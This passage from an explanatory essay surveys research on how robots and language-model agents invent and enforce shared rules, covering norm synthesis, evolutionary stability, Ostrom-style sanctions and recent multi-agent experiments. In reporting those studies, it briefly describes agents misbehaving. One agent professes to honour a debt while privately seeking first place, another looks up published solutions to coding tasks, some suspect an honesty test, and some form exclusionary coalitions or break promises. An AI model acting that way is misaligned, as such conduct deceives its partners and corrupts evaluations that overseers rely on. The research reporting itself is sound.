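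| *s*, *v*₁, *t*, *s*, *u*₁, *t* | Bad | At least one of *u*₁ and *v*₁ is not a deadline |
| *s*, *u*₁, *v*₂, *u*₃, *t* | Good | At least one of *u*₁, *v*₂ and *u*₃ is a deadline |

A few shorter records rule out other readings, so the only choice left is which situations count as deadlines. For each variable, exactly one of its two situations must be a deadline, which amounts to setting the variable to true or false. The last record in the table represents the clause given above and can be good only if that clause is satisfied. A norm that fits all the records therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution, and the solution can be read from the norm's deadlines.

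This result concerns the worst case, so robots may still be able to find a norm, but they can't rely on brute force. Suppose the records contain 10 situations. Each of the norm's three parts can be any selection of them, which gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible prohibitions. A computer that checks a million per second would need about 18 minutes. With 20 situations there are 2⁶⁰ possibilities, and the same computer would need over 36,000 years. Better search methods can often avoid most of this work. Making the smallest change to an existing norm so that it fits the records is also NP-complete, so starting from a rule that people already accept doesn't avoid the problem.

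They can partly escape it by accepting a rule that is slightly wrong. Requiring an exact fit is unreasonable anyway, since a robot may break a good rule without getting stuck, or obey it and get stuck behind a fallen box. Suppose, for illustration, that jams prevent 30% of the crossings a group could make on a clear floor. An imperfect rule prevents four-fifths of those jams but makes robots wait unnecessarily, which reduces the remaining crossings by 10%. The group now makes 0.94 × 0.90, or about 85%, of its possible crossings, compared with 70% before. Dell'Anna and colleagues left approximate norms for future work, but IRON already does something similar. In the typical run, it tried only 16 norms and kept any that did well enough.

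### What the vocabulary leaves out

A program can write only the rules its language can express. IRON's norms refer to what a car sees now, so they can't refer to whose turn it is.

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, proved that some problems have no solution without this kind of memory. In their simplest example, a producer makes one item at a time and two consumers want it. A fixed rule can exclude one consumer, who then never gets anything, or leave the choice open, so that the producer might serve the same consumer forever. A rule that changes state solves this by giving priority to whoever missed out last time.

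Robots waiting at both ends of the corridor are in the same situation. The scene looks identical each time, so a fixed rule based only on that scene will always favour the same end or neither. IRON could process any number of jams without producing a rule for taking turns, because such a rule needs memory. Huang and colleagues also showed that memory makes the search harder. Finding a fixed set of rules is NP-complete, but finding one that can change state is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case, whatever method is used.

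IRON does only moderately well on the test proposed earlier for claims of invention. A designer could read all 216 conditions in an afternoon, so no single norm would be very surprising. The combination might be, since there are about 88 million ways to choose four of the 216. But IRON could never have proposed a traffic regulator, because its language would first need a way to assign a role, an action for transmitting "stop", and a way to refer to the robot that sent the message. A designer who added all this would already have a regulator in mind, or something close to it.

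The designer's categories also limit how SIMON can generalise. It can generalise from ambulances and police cars to emergency vehicles because the designer gave it a diagram that groups them together. If the danger came from vehicles that are slow to brake, and the diagram had no such group, SIMON could not form a rule about them.

The more recent *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) combines an agent's own exploration with imitation of experts to learn norms as short, readable constraints that allow exceptions. This would make it easier for a designer to check what a robot had learned. However, an agent that learns from experts mainly recovers norms the experts already follow, and robots in a new kind of jam may have no expert to imitate.

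Designers could provide a much richer language, but the robots would need more experience to use it. A car that sees three cells can be in 125 situations, one that sees five, as in Silk, can be in 3,125, and one that sees ten can be in nearly 10 million. IRON writes a norm for a situation only after a collision has happened in it. Merging norms reduces the number of collisions required, and so does predicting conflicts one step ahead, as Silk does. But robots with a language rich enough to surprise their designer would probably still have to do most of their learning in simulation, where the designer also decides which kinds of trouble can occur.

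## What makes a new rule binding on the other robots?

Suppose a program or one of the robots has come up with a good rule for the corridor. The jams will continue if the other robots don't know the rule, don't accept it, or gain by breaking it.

Ignorance of the rule is the easiest of these problems to fix, but it matters even when only a few robots miss the announcement, because a head-on meeting goes smoothly only if both robots know which one should back out. If the announcement reaches 90% of the robots, both know the rule in 81% of meetings (0.9 × 0.9). If it reaches 70%, that share falls to 49%.

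Whether robots accept a new rule depends on how much choice they have. IRON's cars took every norm the program sent them, while Silk's could reject a recommendation. A robot may have no reason to adopt a rule from another manufacturer's robots unless it does better by following it. Some rules benefit the robots that follow them once enough others do too, but for other rules the group has to make obedience worthwhile.

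### Letting rival rules compete

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, looked for rules that agents would keep out of self-interest. Like IRON, their program monitors simulated cars at a junction. When cars collide, it records the situation just before the crash as a game, with a role for each car, so that it can recognise the same situation later.

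When two cars collide on crossing paths, the roles are the left-hand car and the right-hand car. A car gets 0 if it collides, 1 if it drives on safely and 0.7 if it stops safely. In each cell below, the left-hand car's payoff comes first.

| | Right-hand car goes | Right-hand car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand car goes | 0, 0 | 1, 0.7 |
| Left-hand car stops | 0.7, 1 | 0.7, 0.7 |

IRON would now send one norm to every car. This program writes four and gives each to a quarter of the cars: never stop, give way to the left, give way to the right, and always stop. It records what the cars earn with each combination of norms, giving more weight to recent results. After each round of 200 ticks, it changes the share of cars that hold each norm:

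new share = old share + old share × (norm's payoff − average payoff).

In the researchers' example, half the cars never stop and half give way to the right. Cars that never stop score 0.25 on average and the others score 0.6, for an overall average of 0.425. The share that gives way then rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425), or about 59%. This equation comes from biology, where it describes how successful types reproduce. Here it represents cars imitating successful cars, although the program does the copying for them.

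### Why no car gains by switching

Suppose almost every car now gives way to the left, and each car is equally likely to be on either side. A single car could expect these payoffs:

| The car's own norm | When on the left | When on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to the left | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Always stop | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Never stop | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give way to the right | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |

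A car does best by following the same norm as the others, so no one has to enforce it. Morales and colleagues call such a norm evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly everyone follows it, no agent is better off switching to a different norm. "Give way to the right" is equally stable, since swapping left and right throughout the table leaves the averages unchanged. The payoffs therefore explain why the cars keep their rule, but not why they have it instead of the opposite one.

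Establishing the rule is harder than keeping it. Suppose half the cars give way to the left and half to the right. A car following either rule earns 0.85 when it meets one with the same rule and 0.35 when it meets one with the other, for an average of 0.6. A car that always stops never collides and earns 0.7 whichever car it meets, so always stopping is better than following either rule. If only these two rules are in use, more than 70% of cars must give way to the left before that rule earns more than always stopping.

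Always stopping can't take over completely, because then nobody would move. Against cars that always stop, a car following either give-way rule earns 0.85. Cars following the more common of the two give-way rules earn more than cars following the other, so a small lead tends to grow. Announcing one rule to everybody would avoid this competition between rules, because all the cars would start with the same norm and none would have a reason to leave it.

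### Stable rules that don't work

In 1,000 simulations, the cars took an average of 54 rounds to settle. The program found 64 situations that needed a norm. When only one of two cars had to stop, the cars adopted "give way to the right" 49% of the time and "give way to the left" 51%. When both had to stop, for example because a wreck blocked the way, they always learned to stop.

Cars were less cautious behind another car that might or might not brake. According to the paper's text, they adopted a norm to stop and keep their distance in 90% of these cases and took the risk in the other 10%. One table reverses these figures, but the text fits the paper's other results better.

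Morales and colleagues also tested whether other norms could displace a stable set. They ran 100 simulations in which all the cars started with such a set and newcomers with random alternatives arrived in each of 400 rounds. The newcomers sometimes became numerous enough to disturb the original norms, but by the end of every simulation the whole population followed those norms again.

These results depend heavily on how much worse a collision is than stopping. The researchers varied the payoff *s* for stopping safely across 11 values from 0 to 1 and ran 1,000 simulations for each. When everyone gives way to the left, following the rule earns (1 + *s*)/2, compared with 1/2 for never stopping and *s* for always stopping. The rule's advantage is therefore *s*/2 over never stopping, which disappears when *s* is 0, and (1 − *s*)/2 over always stopping, which disappears when *s* is 1.

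When *s* was 0, a car lost nothing by risking a collision instead of stopping. The cars took 286 rounds to settle on never giving way, which prevented no collisions. With *s* between 0.1 and 0.3, their norms prevented up to 80% of collisions, and with *s* at 0.7 or 0.8, up to 93%. When *s* was 1, cars that met at a crossing both stopped indefinitely. This prevented every collision, but the cars never reached their destinations.

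A stable rule can therefore be useless or harmful. The cars kept whichever rules suited the payoffs, which the designer had chosen. They always obeyed the norm they held, so the simulations tested which norm a car would adopt, but not whether the car would break that norm. The researchers acknowledged that their method can't produce norms for a goal that the individual cars don't share, and they planned to add sanctions.

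The corridor would need them, because a robot often gains by slipping past a "stop" signal.

### Voting, monitoring and punishment

Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources give people a say in the rules that affect them, and also call for monitors and for penalties that start small. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) turned six of her eight principles into formal rules for software agents.

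Their institution has members and three offices. A gatekeeper admits members, a monitor reports violations, and a head runs votes, hands out resources and imposes sanctions. Any agent can send a message saying that another is suspended, but the message takes effect only if the sender holds the right office. The researchers call this authority an institutionalised power. The corridor regulator's "stop" works the same way.

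To change how the group shares its resource, the head opens a ballot, each member votes once, and the head closes the ballot. The rules require the head to announce the result that follows from the votes, and the announcement changes the rule for everyone. If a member later takes more than its allocation and the monitor notices, the head can suspend it. The member can appeal, and if the appeal succeeds, the head cancels the sanction and removes the offence from the member's record.

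Pitt and colleagues tested these arrangements with 120 simulated agents, 100 of them members. They shared a pool of up to 10,000 units, which refilled at a rate that changed every 50 time steps. A member typically asked for 50 units at a time. Members voted to serve requests in order of arrival when the pool was fairly full, and to ration otherwise. An institution failed if it emptied its pool or lost all its members. The researchers ran each version 100 times, for up to 500 steps.

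Voting helped even when every member obeyed the rules. With good monitoring of outsiders and an outside authority setting the allocation rule, most institutions emptied their pools after about 140 steps. When the members chose the rule themselves, all 100 institutions survived. But the members voted at every step, while the outside authority applied the same criterion only once every 50 steps. Much of the benefit may have come from reacting faster, and an authority that reviewed its choice more often might have done as well.

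The researchers then made the group harder to govern. Half the members could take up to 20% more than their share, and 5% of members took the wrong amount by mistake. With voting but no monitoring of members, four-fifths of the institutions failed before step 140. Monitoring saved nearly all of them, but they expelled members for a first offence, and each institution expelled far more than 50, many for honest mistakes.

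Graduated sanctions worked better. A member went without resources for five steps after a first offence, ten after a second and 15 after a third, and was expelled only after that. No institution emptied its pool, and many more members stayed. Adding appeals kept even more of them, although a few pools ran out because some deliberate offenders escaped punishment. Over an institution's lifetime, the agents took a total of 765,000 units from the pool without monitoring, 1 million with monitoring, 1.54 million with graduated sanctions and 1.58 million with appeals.

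This scale sets penalties by the number of offences, regardless of how serious they are. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) instead describes Ostrom's principle as making the penalty depend on the seriousness of the violation. That seems better for the corridor, because a robot that ignores "stop" when nobody is coming does less harm than one that blocks a full queue for ten minutes.

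Expulsion is also less useful for robots than it sounds. An expelled agent in the simulation became an outsider but could still take from the pool, so the institution had to keep monitoring it. A robot expelled from the corridor's institution still takes up space and has no standing left to lose. The group would have to physically keep it out or get someone to remove it.

### How much monitoring is worth paying for?

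Each check on a member used 50 units from the pool, as much as a member usually asked for, so checking 10% of the members at every step used as much as ten members' requests. Pitt and colleagues compared this with checking 1% and with no checks, this time with expulsion for a first offence and no honest mistakes. The table shows the total that the agents took from the pool, in thousands of units, out of a theoretical maximum of 2,002.

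| | No monitoring | 1% of members checked | 10% of members checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members obey | 1,987 | 1,829 | 405 |
| Half the members take too much | 606 | 734 | 1,306 |

Frequent checks more than doubled the total in the dishonest group and cut it by four-fifths in the honest one, where monitoring used up every pool before step 150. A robot group would therefore need to know roughly how honest its members are before deciding how closely to watch them, but it can find that out only by watching. It could start with frequent checks and reduce them if it finds little dishonesty, though the simulated institutions couldn't adjust their own monitoring.

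By a rough calculation, the graduated penalties would deter a robot that weighs gains against losses only if the monitor checks often enough. A member entitled to 50 units gains 10 by taking 20% too much. If caught, it loses five steps of resources, worth up to 250 units. Assuming the full 250-unit loss, a 10% chance of a check makes the expected loss 25 units, which is more than the gain, while a 1% chance makes it only 2.5. The simulated members didn't make this calculation, but they could become more compliant after a sanction.

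Silva and Lima foresaw a way to defeat such penalties. A group of robots that opposes a rule could offer to pay the fines of any robot that breaks it, and add a prize. The 250-unit loss would then no longer deter robots from breaking the rule, however often the monitor checked.

Communication can restrain people even without sanctions. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) reports laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous participants took too much from a shared resource, but took less once they could talk to one another. Standard game theory did not predict this reduction. A robot that responds only to payoffs would presumably behave as the theory predicts, so its designer can't count on talk alone to restrain it.

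Pitt and colleagues concluded that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for an institution to last. That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with one simulated resource, especially since their groups of honest agents did better without monitoring. The experiment does show that agents can run votes, checks and punishments through explicit rules, and that these can keep a group going when some members cheat. The agents governed themselves by choosing between two allocation rules that the researchers had written, but they did not invent any rules. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, has since proposed using Ostrom's principles to govern AI agents inside companies, as part of a theoretical framework.

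### Changing a rule

A rule that suited the group when it was adopted may stop working. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, describe ways to revise such rules. Their norms have a sanction as well as the condition, the requirement or ban, and the deadline described earlier. In the corridor, the sanction might be to send violators to the back of the queue.

Relaxing a norm permits more behaviour, and strengthening it permits less. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The system's goal is for no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs at least 40. Raising the limit to 20 km/h cuts the minimum to 30 minutes. The system could also apply the old limit only in heavy traffic, or only on the first half of the road.

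The researchers also suggest cutting the fine to €5 so that more drivers break the limit and meet the goal. This might work, but it seems the worst of these options because the group would keep a rule it wants its members to ignore. A newcomer that takes the rule seriously would hold everyone up.

Some changes make a norm neither stricter nor looser. In another example from Dell'Anna and colleagues, two cars wait at opposite ends of a narrowed road, and the norm always gives priority to the same end. This works in light traffic, but when many cars arrive at the favoured end, the queue at the other end grows too long. One possible change reverses the priority, which forbids what the old norm required. The effects of such a change are harder to predict than those of relaxing a norm. They didn't test any of these revisions, and they assumed perfect monitoring.

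Silva and Lima proposed "institutional imagination", which would let robots first work out what might happen if the other end of the corridor had priority. This would be much safer than testing rival norms on real traffic, the way the evolutionary method tests them on simulated cars, but the predictions would be only as accurate as the robots' model of the corridor. Some institutions would have procedures for changing their own rules, and robots could also deliberately abandon an institution.

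Silva and Lima also let a rule drift when no robot opposes the change. This takes little effort, but silence doesn't always mean agreement. Suppose the regulators keep each direction open for 60 seconds, and one of them extends its turn by two seconds. If nobody objects and this happens 29 more times, each turn lasts two minutes. The robots at the other end may never have noticed a change large enough to oppose. A log of past versions would let them compare today's rule with the one they first adopted, and help them restore an old rule if they needed it again.

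Changing a rule also takes time and resources. Pitt and colleagues left out the resources used in holding votes and switching rules, but noted that a vote to reduce monitoring might use a lot of them at first and save more later if few members cheat. If robots voted again on who goes first after every jam, they might spend more time voting than they lost in the corridor, and none of them could rely on the current rule.

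### Who chooses the voting method?

A group that adopts rules by voting needs a way to count the votes, and the choice of method can decide the result. Suppose nine robots rank three proposals for the corridor:

| Robots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Loaded robots first | Batches | Regulators |
| 3 | Regulators | Batches | Loaded robots first |
| 2 | Batches | Regulators | Loaded robots first |

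Pitt and colleagues list three voting methods a group could use. Under plurality, the proposal with the most first choices wins, so "loaded robots first" wins with four. Under a runoff, the top two proposals go to a second round, and regulators beat "loaded robots first" by five votes to four. Under the Borda count, a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, so batches win with 11 points to eight for each of the others.

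Voting on which method to use wouldn't settle the choice. If each robot ranks the methods by the proposal they would produce, four robots prefer plurality, then Borda, then the runoff, and the rest of the table carries over similarly. Each of the three methods then selects itself. A vote on how to choose the method would raise the same question, so someone has to supply a first procedure that the group didn't adopt through an earlier one.

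In the system built by Pitt and colleagues, members could in principle vote on the voting method, but that vote used a method the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers also fixed who could be head, though they suggested that in practice a separate decision process would make this appointment. Their work builds on a framework by Artikis in which agents can interrupt one procedure to start a second that changes it. They can interrupt the second procedure in the same way. A program has a limited number of these levels, so its designer has to write the highest one.

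Silva and Lima accepted in 2007 that the designer must shape the first version of any system of robot institutions, and wrote that robots would later live with a mixture of inherited and new institutions. They set three conditions for the first version: no single robot or small group should make all the decisions, different robots should have authority over different matters, and the group should be able to remove robots from power.

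The robots' first rule can emerge from learning, without a vote, as keeping to one side does. The robots could then use that convention to start a more formal institution, for example by treating whichever robot they already tend to follow as the head. This avoids a written constitution, but the designer still decides how the robots learn and what counts as success. In the evolutionary method, the designer also wrote the equation that determines how quickly successful norms spread.

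Robots could still govern themselves if the designer wrote their first procedure for making rules, since people also inherit the rules under which they make new ones. Whether the robots can later replace that procedure matters more. If every robot must agree to change the voting method, one robot that benefits from the old method can block the change forever. If a simple majority is enough, five of the nine robots could give themselves permanent priority in the corridor and then abolish voting.

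## Can agents that use language make institutions by talking?

A group can vote only on rules that somebody has proposed, and the rule-writing programs described so far could propose very few. IRON's rules could refer to what a car sees in three cells, but not to whose turn it was. A language model is a program that learns to write text from huge amounts of it. A robot that runs on one could propose something like, "We keep meeting halfway. From now on, five of us go through at a time, and the last one out tells the other side." No designer has to list that rule in advance. The robot could also defend the rule to a robot that would rather go first, and write it down for one that arrives later.

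A proposal becomes an institution only if the other agents accept it, remember it and follow it even when doing so is against their interests. Several recent experiments show how far language models can do this, at least in software.

### Agreeing on a letter

Language models can settle on a convention without discussing it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Two randomly paired agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent sees a record of its last five meetings but is not told that it belongs to a group.

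Groups running on three of the four models agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds, and those running on the oldest took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Simpler agents learn to keep left or right in a similar way.

More surprisingly, groups had preferences their members lacked. When the only letters were Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 started with M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split, but by the third meeting they chose it 56.3% of the time. The agents treated mirror-image histories differently. After two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each extra M became part of another agent's history and increased the imbalance. Testing one agent at the start would not have shown which letter the group would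 favour.

The researchers also added agents that always played the rival letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2, and also depended on which letter the group had started with. Experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25%.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that the agents were nearly identical and had only two conventions to choose from. The main runs offered ten, but the point about identical agents is fair. A bigger limitation for this question is that the agents never talked to one another. They used language to reason about their records but had no way to propose a rule.

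### Five agents and one computer

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave agents a reason and a means to talk. Five agents each had to rebuild a computer program from a working copy and its documentation, without seeing the original code. They could find out what the program did only by running it, and they shared one machine that served one agent at a time. Each agent had 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits to spend on machine time. After each task, the agent wrote a report for its own later use and moved on to a different program, for up to four tasks.

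To get the machine, an agent had to join a round of negotiation. It stated which place in the queue and how many seconds (at most 300) it wanted, and how much it would pay. It then gave its reasons and could exchange private messages before ranking the candidates on a ballot. A scheduler turned the ballots into a queue. The deadline clock stopped during negotiation but ran while an agent waited for its turn.

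The designers therefore supplied the auction, the ballots and the private channel. They also told the agents to rank one another mainly by price, but left them to work out how to handle ties or an agent that was nearly out of time.

Kumar and colleagues count a rule, norm or commitment as an emergent institution if the agents devise it themselves and it lasts beyond the round in which they made it and affects who later gets the machine. This is looser than the broad definition used so far, because a private deal between two agents qualifies even if the other three don't know about it.

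### How a favour became a precedent

A rule began to form in one run with the model GLM-5.2. In round 6, worker 3 accepted third place behind a lower bidder so that worker 5 would not run out of time.

In round 8, worker 3 made the highest bid, 300 credits. Worker 4 bid 250 for 175 seconds on the machine and had 175.7 seconds left, so it could not wait for anyone. Worker 3 ranked worker 4 first and said it was following the same principle as before. Worker 4 also cited round 6 in support.

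Worker 5 objected. It too had bid 250, and it needed only 90 seconds, with about 245 seconds left before its deadline. It would finish 20 seconds late if it went after worker 4, but if it went first, worker 4 would miss its deadline. Worker 5 argued that the shorter job should win the tie. Worker 3 replied that the job with the tighter deadline should win, a principle that had protected worker 5 two rounds earlier but now favored worker 4.

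The agents were still using the precedent in round 22. Worker 2 had the highest bid and wanted 250 seconds. If it had gone first, worker 1, with 116 seconds left, would have lost its turn. Worker 3, which needed 90 seconds and had 293 left, would have lost its turn too. The agents agreed to put workers 1 and 3 first, although worker 1 had bid only 90 credits.

Worker 2 accepted this but argued that price should decide the remaining two places. Worker 4 would have had a margin of 11 seconds going third, while worker 2 had 55 seconds going last. According to worker 1's reasoning, worker 2 gave way. All four turns now fitted.

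Agents without language could have learned to give way to whoever had the least time, but they could not have told worker 5 why it lost. Without language, worker 2 also could not have accepted the rule for two places while disputing it for the others.

However, the rule worked only because the agents shared their remaining time, which the designers had told them to keep private. Nobody could check the figures, so an agent could have jumped the queue by understating its time, just as a vehicle at the crossing could by exaggerating its delay.

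Agents running on another model, Kimi K3, went further and made a rule about other rules. In round 26, one of them agreed that a tie-break used only by the agent it benefits is just self-preference. Two rounds later, that agent and another had each bid 1,000 credits, and the other agent offered it first place on grounds of seniority. Seniority was the only tie-break in its favour, and it declined. The agreement comes close to Ostrom's collective-choice rules, since it limits which rules the agents may use to settle a dispute.

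### Which models made rules?

Kumar and colleagues defined 21 types of behaviour and had three language models look for them in the transcripts. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each behaviour appeared during a single task.

| Model | Returning favours | Forming coalitions | Protecting a reputation | Making rules | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 | 44 |
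| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The researchers count the first four behaviours as institutional but not the last, which is a standard scheduling method. The newest large models showed far more institutional behaviour than older or cheaper ones. Giving Luna more time to reason did not produce any favours, coalitions or concern for reputation.

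Not all of this behaviour was good for the group. In 2 to 6% of rounds, agents running on Opus 5, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 formed coalitions that shut others out.

The percentages are of little use for judging how many rules lasted, because a round counts as rule-making if an agent proposes a rule, even if every agent has forgotten it an hour later. Much of the other behaviour was deals between particular agents, some of which lasted only until the next tie. Rules that applied to the whole group, such as settling ties by the lowest task number, are closer to the kind needed in a corridor.

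The best evidence that agents built on earlier rounds comes from removing their memory. Without it, GLM-5.3 agents returned no favours, formed no coalitions and never appealed to reputation. However, the prompt told agents without a history not to act as though a peer had said anything before, which weakens this evidence.

For the agents that did have a memory, a program summarized older rounds, with instructions to keep conditional promises and any rule for resolving ties. The designers did not write the rules, but they made sure the agents would remember them.

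Even so, many arrangements broke down. Bids rose during a run, and with Kimi K3 the median winning bid went from 300 to 875 credits. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the agents' reports contributed to the breakdowns, because the report instructions told agents to give up any strategy that had not let them finish the task. Since the tasks were nearly impossible, agents could end up giving up good rules along with bad ones.

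In one comparison, the need for rules seems to have encouraged agents to make them. When agents could change their bids during a negotiation, the share of records in which they made or cited rules rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third. When bids were fixed, the share fell from 48% to 37%. The researchers hypothesize that agents turned to rules they already had because repeated haggling gained them little. If so, this is close to creating an institution "out of need".

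### Did the rules help?

Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the agents did better with their institutions than without them. No model finished a program in the first task, partly because the researchers wanted tasks hard enough to keep the agents competing for the machine. They also did not compare the agents with a central scheduler.

The deadline rule seems to have been useful in round 22, since two agents would have lost their turns if ranked by price alone. But a simple scheduler with everyone's deadlines could have found the same order without discussion. The agents' advantage was that they could decide deadlines mattered even though their instructions emphasised price.

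### Electing someone to hand out the work

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, had agents vote on who would control a scarce resource. Each simulated world had six agents and ran for 25 days, with three paid tasks available each day. Agents needed the pay because they used energy every day and stopped for good when it ran out. They could campaign, vote, send messages and give one another energy.

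In six worlds, the winner of the election decided who got the tasks. In six others, the agents held the same elections but the system assigned tasks at random. When the winner controlled the tasks, agents offered access to them ten times and traded votes for access three times. They did neither when the system assigned the tasks.

Elected allocators gave themselves more of the work, and inequality increased. But there were fewer days when no one assigned tasks, and the longest time an agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter on average. The officials favoured themselves but still gave the group a more reliable service, much as the robots with an assembler could afford a moderate fee.

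These agents voted for officials rather than rules, and the designers had written the election procedure. The agents themselves added the trade in votes and promises around it. Three trades in six worlds are too few to show that such trading had become an established practice.

In four further worlds, where running out of energy had no consequences, agents promised access to tasks 36 times and kept only nine of those promises. Only one of the rest counted as a strict breach, probably because many of the agents never gained the power to grant access. Zhang and Shang could tell which promises were kept because they checked what agents wrote against what the system recorded.

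Such checks matter even when an agent claims to be honouring a deal. In SCARCE, a GLM-5.3 agent owed another agent first place at their next tie. It wrote that it would honour the debt in full, since "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Yet in the same round, it sent messages asking to take first place itself.

### Talking in a corridor

None of these agents had a body, and robots that negotiated in a narrow corridor would face problems that the experiments avoided.

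Kumar and colleagues found that when negotiation counted towards the deadline, agents sometimes saw it as lost time, avoided it, and left the scheduler to decide. Robots would have good reason to do the same, since talking always takes them time. Suppose two robots argue for 30 seconds whenever they meet, while four others wait behind them. After ten meetings, the group has lost 30 robot-minutes. If all 20 robots in a group instead stopped for one minute to agree on a rule, they would lose 20 robot-minutes. Talking is therefore better suited to making a rule in advance than to settling each encounter.

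The robots would also have to turn the sentence into movement. "Loaded robots go first" leaves open whether a robot carrying an empty crate counts as loaded. If one robot counts it as loaded and the other doesn't, they can still block each other even though each is following the rule as it interprets it. The Petri-net controller described earlier offers one way to avoid this. A language model could translate the agreed sentence into a start condition, an end condition and a set of actions, and send the same version to every robot. People could then check that version before any robot used it.

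Agents that run on the same model may agree more easily than a mixed group would. One SCARCE agent chose to settle ties by task number because every other agent could arrive at that rule without coordinating. A robot from another manufacturer might find a different rule just as obvious. Kumar and colleagues expect real groups to include several models, and warn that agents running on cheaper models may be unable to join the coalitions that frontier agents form.

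### Invention or recall?

Language models are trained on text about queues, traffic codes and voting. Giving the next turn to whoever has the nearest deadline is a standard scheduling method, and worker 3's principle resembles how hospitals treat the most urgent patients first. An apparent invention may therefore come from the training text or from a suggestion in the prompt.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that, in the naming game, an agent reproducing its training data would look the same as one taking part in a spontaneous convention. They described the game to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave the correct strategy, which is to repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that the players would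 converge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that the game was presented to the models as having one opponent. If each agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Agents following a script also would not have abandoned an established letter because a few others kept playing another one. The researchers accepted that contamination from training data is a real problem. In informal tests with another well-known game, most models' explanations cited published research as the basis for their choices.

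The reply works well for the group's behaviour. A model's training text may include the advice to repeat what succeeds, but that advice doesn't determine whether the group will choose Q or M. The reply works less well for the individual agents, because they may well have learned how to play such a game from that text.

Several controls could help separate recall from invention, and these studies used some of them:

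| Control | What it could show | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether it recognises the task | Whether it knows the material, but not whether it uses it | Barrie and Törnberg |
| Replace familiar words with neutral symbols | Whether the wording prompts the behaviour | Flint Ashery and colleagues; Zhang and Shang |
| Disturb a group that has settled | Whether agents respond to one another or follow a script | Flint Ashery and colleagues |
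| Remove the agents' memory | Whether the behaviour depends on their shared history | Kumar and colleagues |
| Use a new kind of problem, or a model that has never read about the rule | Whether the model can devise the rule for itself | None of them |

When Zhang and Shang replaced political terms with neutral symbols, agents still competed for control of the work, so the word "election" had not caused the competition. But a model can recognise a situation without the usual words, which is why Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game is enough. They would prefer a new game or strict control over the training data. Both are difficult, because researchers have to think of a game worth studying that nobody has written about, and few can train a large model from scratch.

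In early tests for SCARCE with another set of coding tasks, GLM-5.3 looked up the published solutions instead of working them out, so Kumar and colleagues switched to tasks that were harder to cheat on. Agents were then less likely to have remembered the code, but they could still have remembered every rule they proposed for sharing the machine. Some GLM-5.3 agents with no time left also wondered whether the researchers were testing their honesty. An agent that suspects this may keep its promises because it expects a grader to approve.

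The prompt did not suggest the deadline rule, but the model may have learned it from its training data. The agents were instructed to rank one another mainly by price, but worker 3, which had the highest bid, gave up first place.

Perhaps it doesn't matter where a rule came from. People rarely invent institutions from nothing, and a new town that copies its neighbour's traffic code still has a traffic code of its own. Barrie and Törnberg note that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. The traffic controllers that Silva, Pereira and Lima hoped for were also a human idea. On this view, a group makes an institution when it notices a problem, adopts a rule for it and treats the rule as binding.

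This is the better reading of the 2015 goal, which was about need rather than originality. People who share a building with robots are also more likely to understand familiar rules. But borrowing weakens the claim that agents compose rules no designer could have listed. Although a language can express an unlimited number of rules, all eight models in SCARCE turned to shortest job first, which a designer could have listed in advance, in 14 to 50% of rounds.

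Recall will also be least useful when robots can do something that people seldom do. Suppose a loaded robot and an empty one meet in the corridor with no others behind them. If they can pass items to each other, the loaded robot can hand over its load, and both can turn round. The item still reaches the other room, without either robot waiting for the other to back out. Robots that adopted this practice without having read about it would be much stronger evidence of invention than robots that formed a queue.

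## What does an institution cost in autonomy, and who pays?

Any rule takes options away from the robots it binds. A robot that has to stop for a traffic regulator loses the option to keep going, whether a person wrote the rule, the robots worked it out or a language model recalled it from a traffic code. If designers write the rules, the robots also have no say in them. If robots write the rules, people have less control over the robots' behavior and find it harder to predict.

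### Autonomy from whom?

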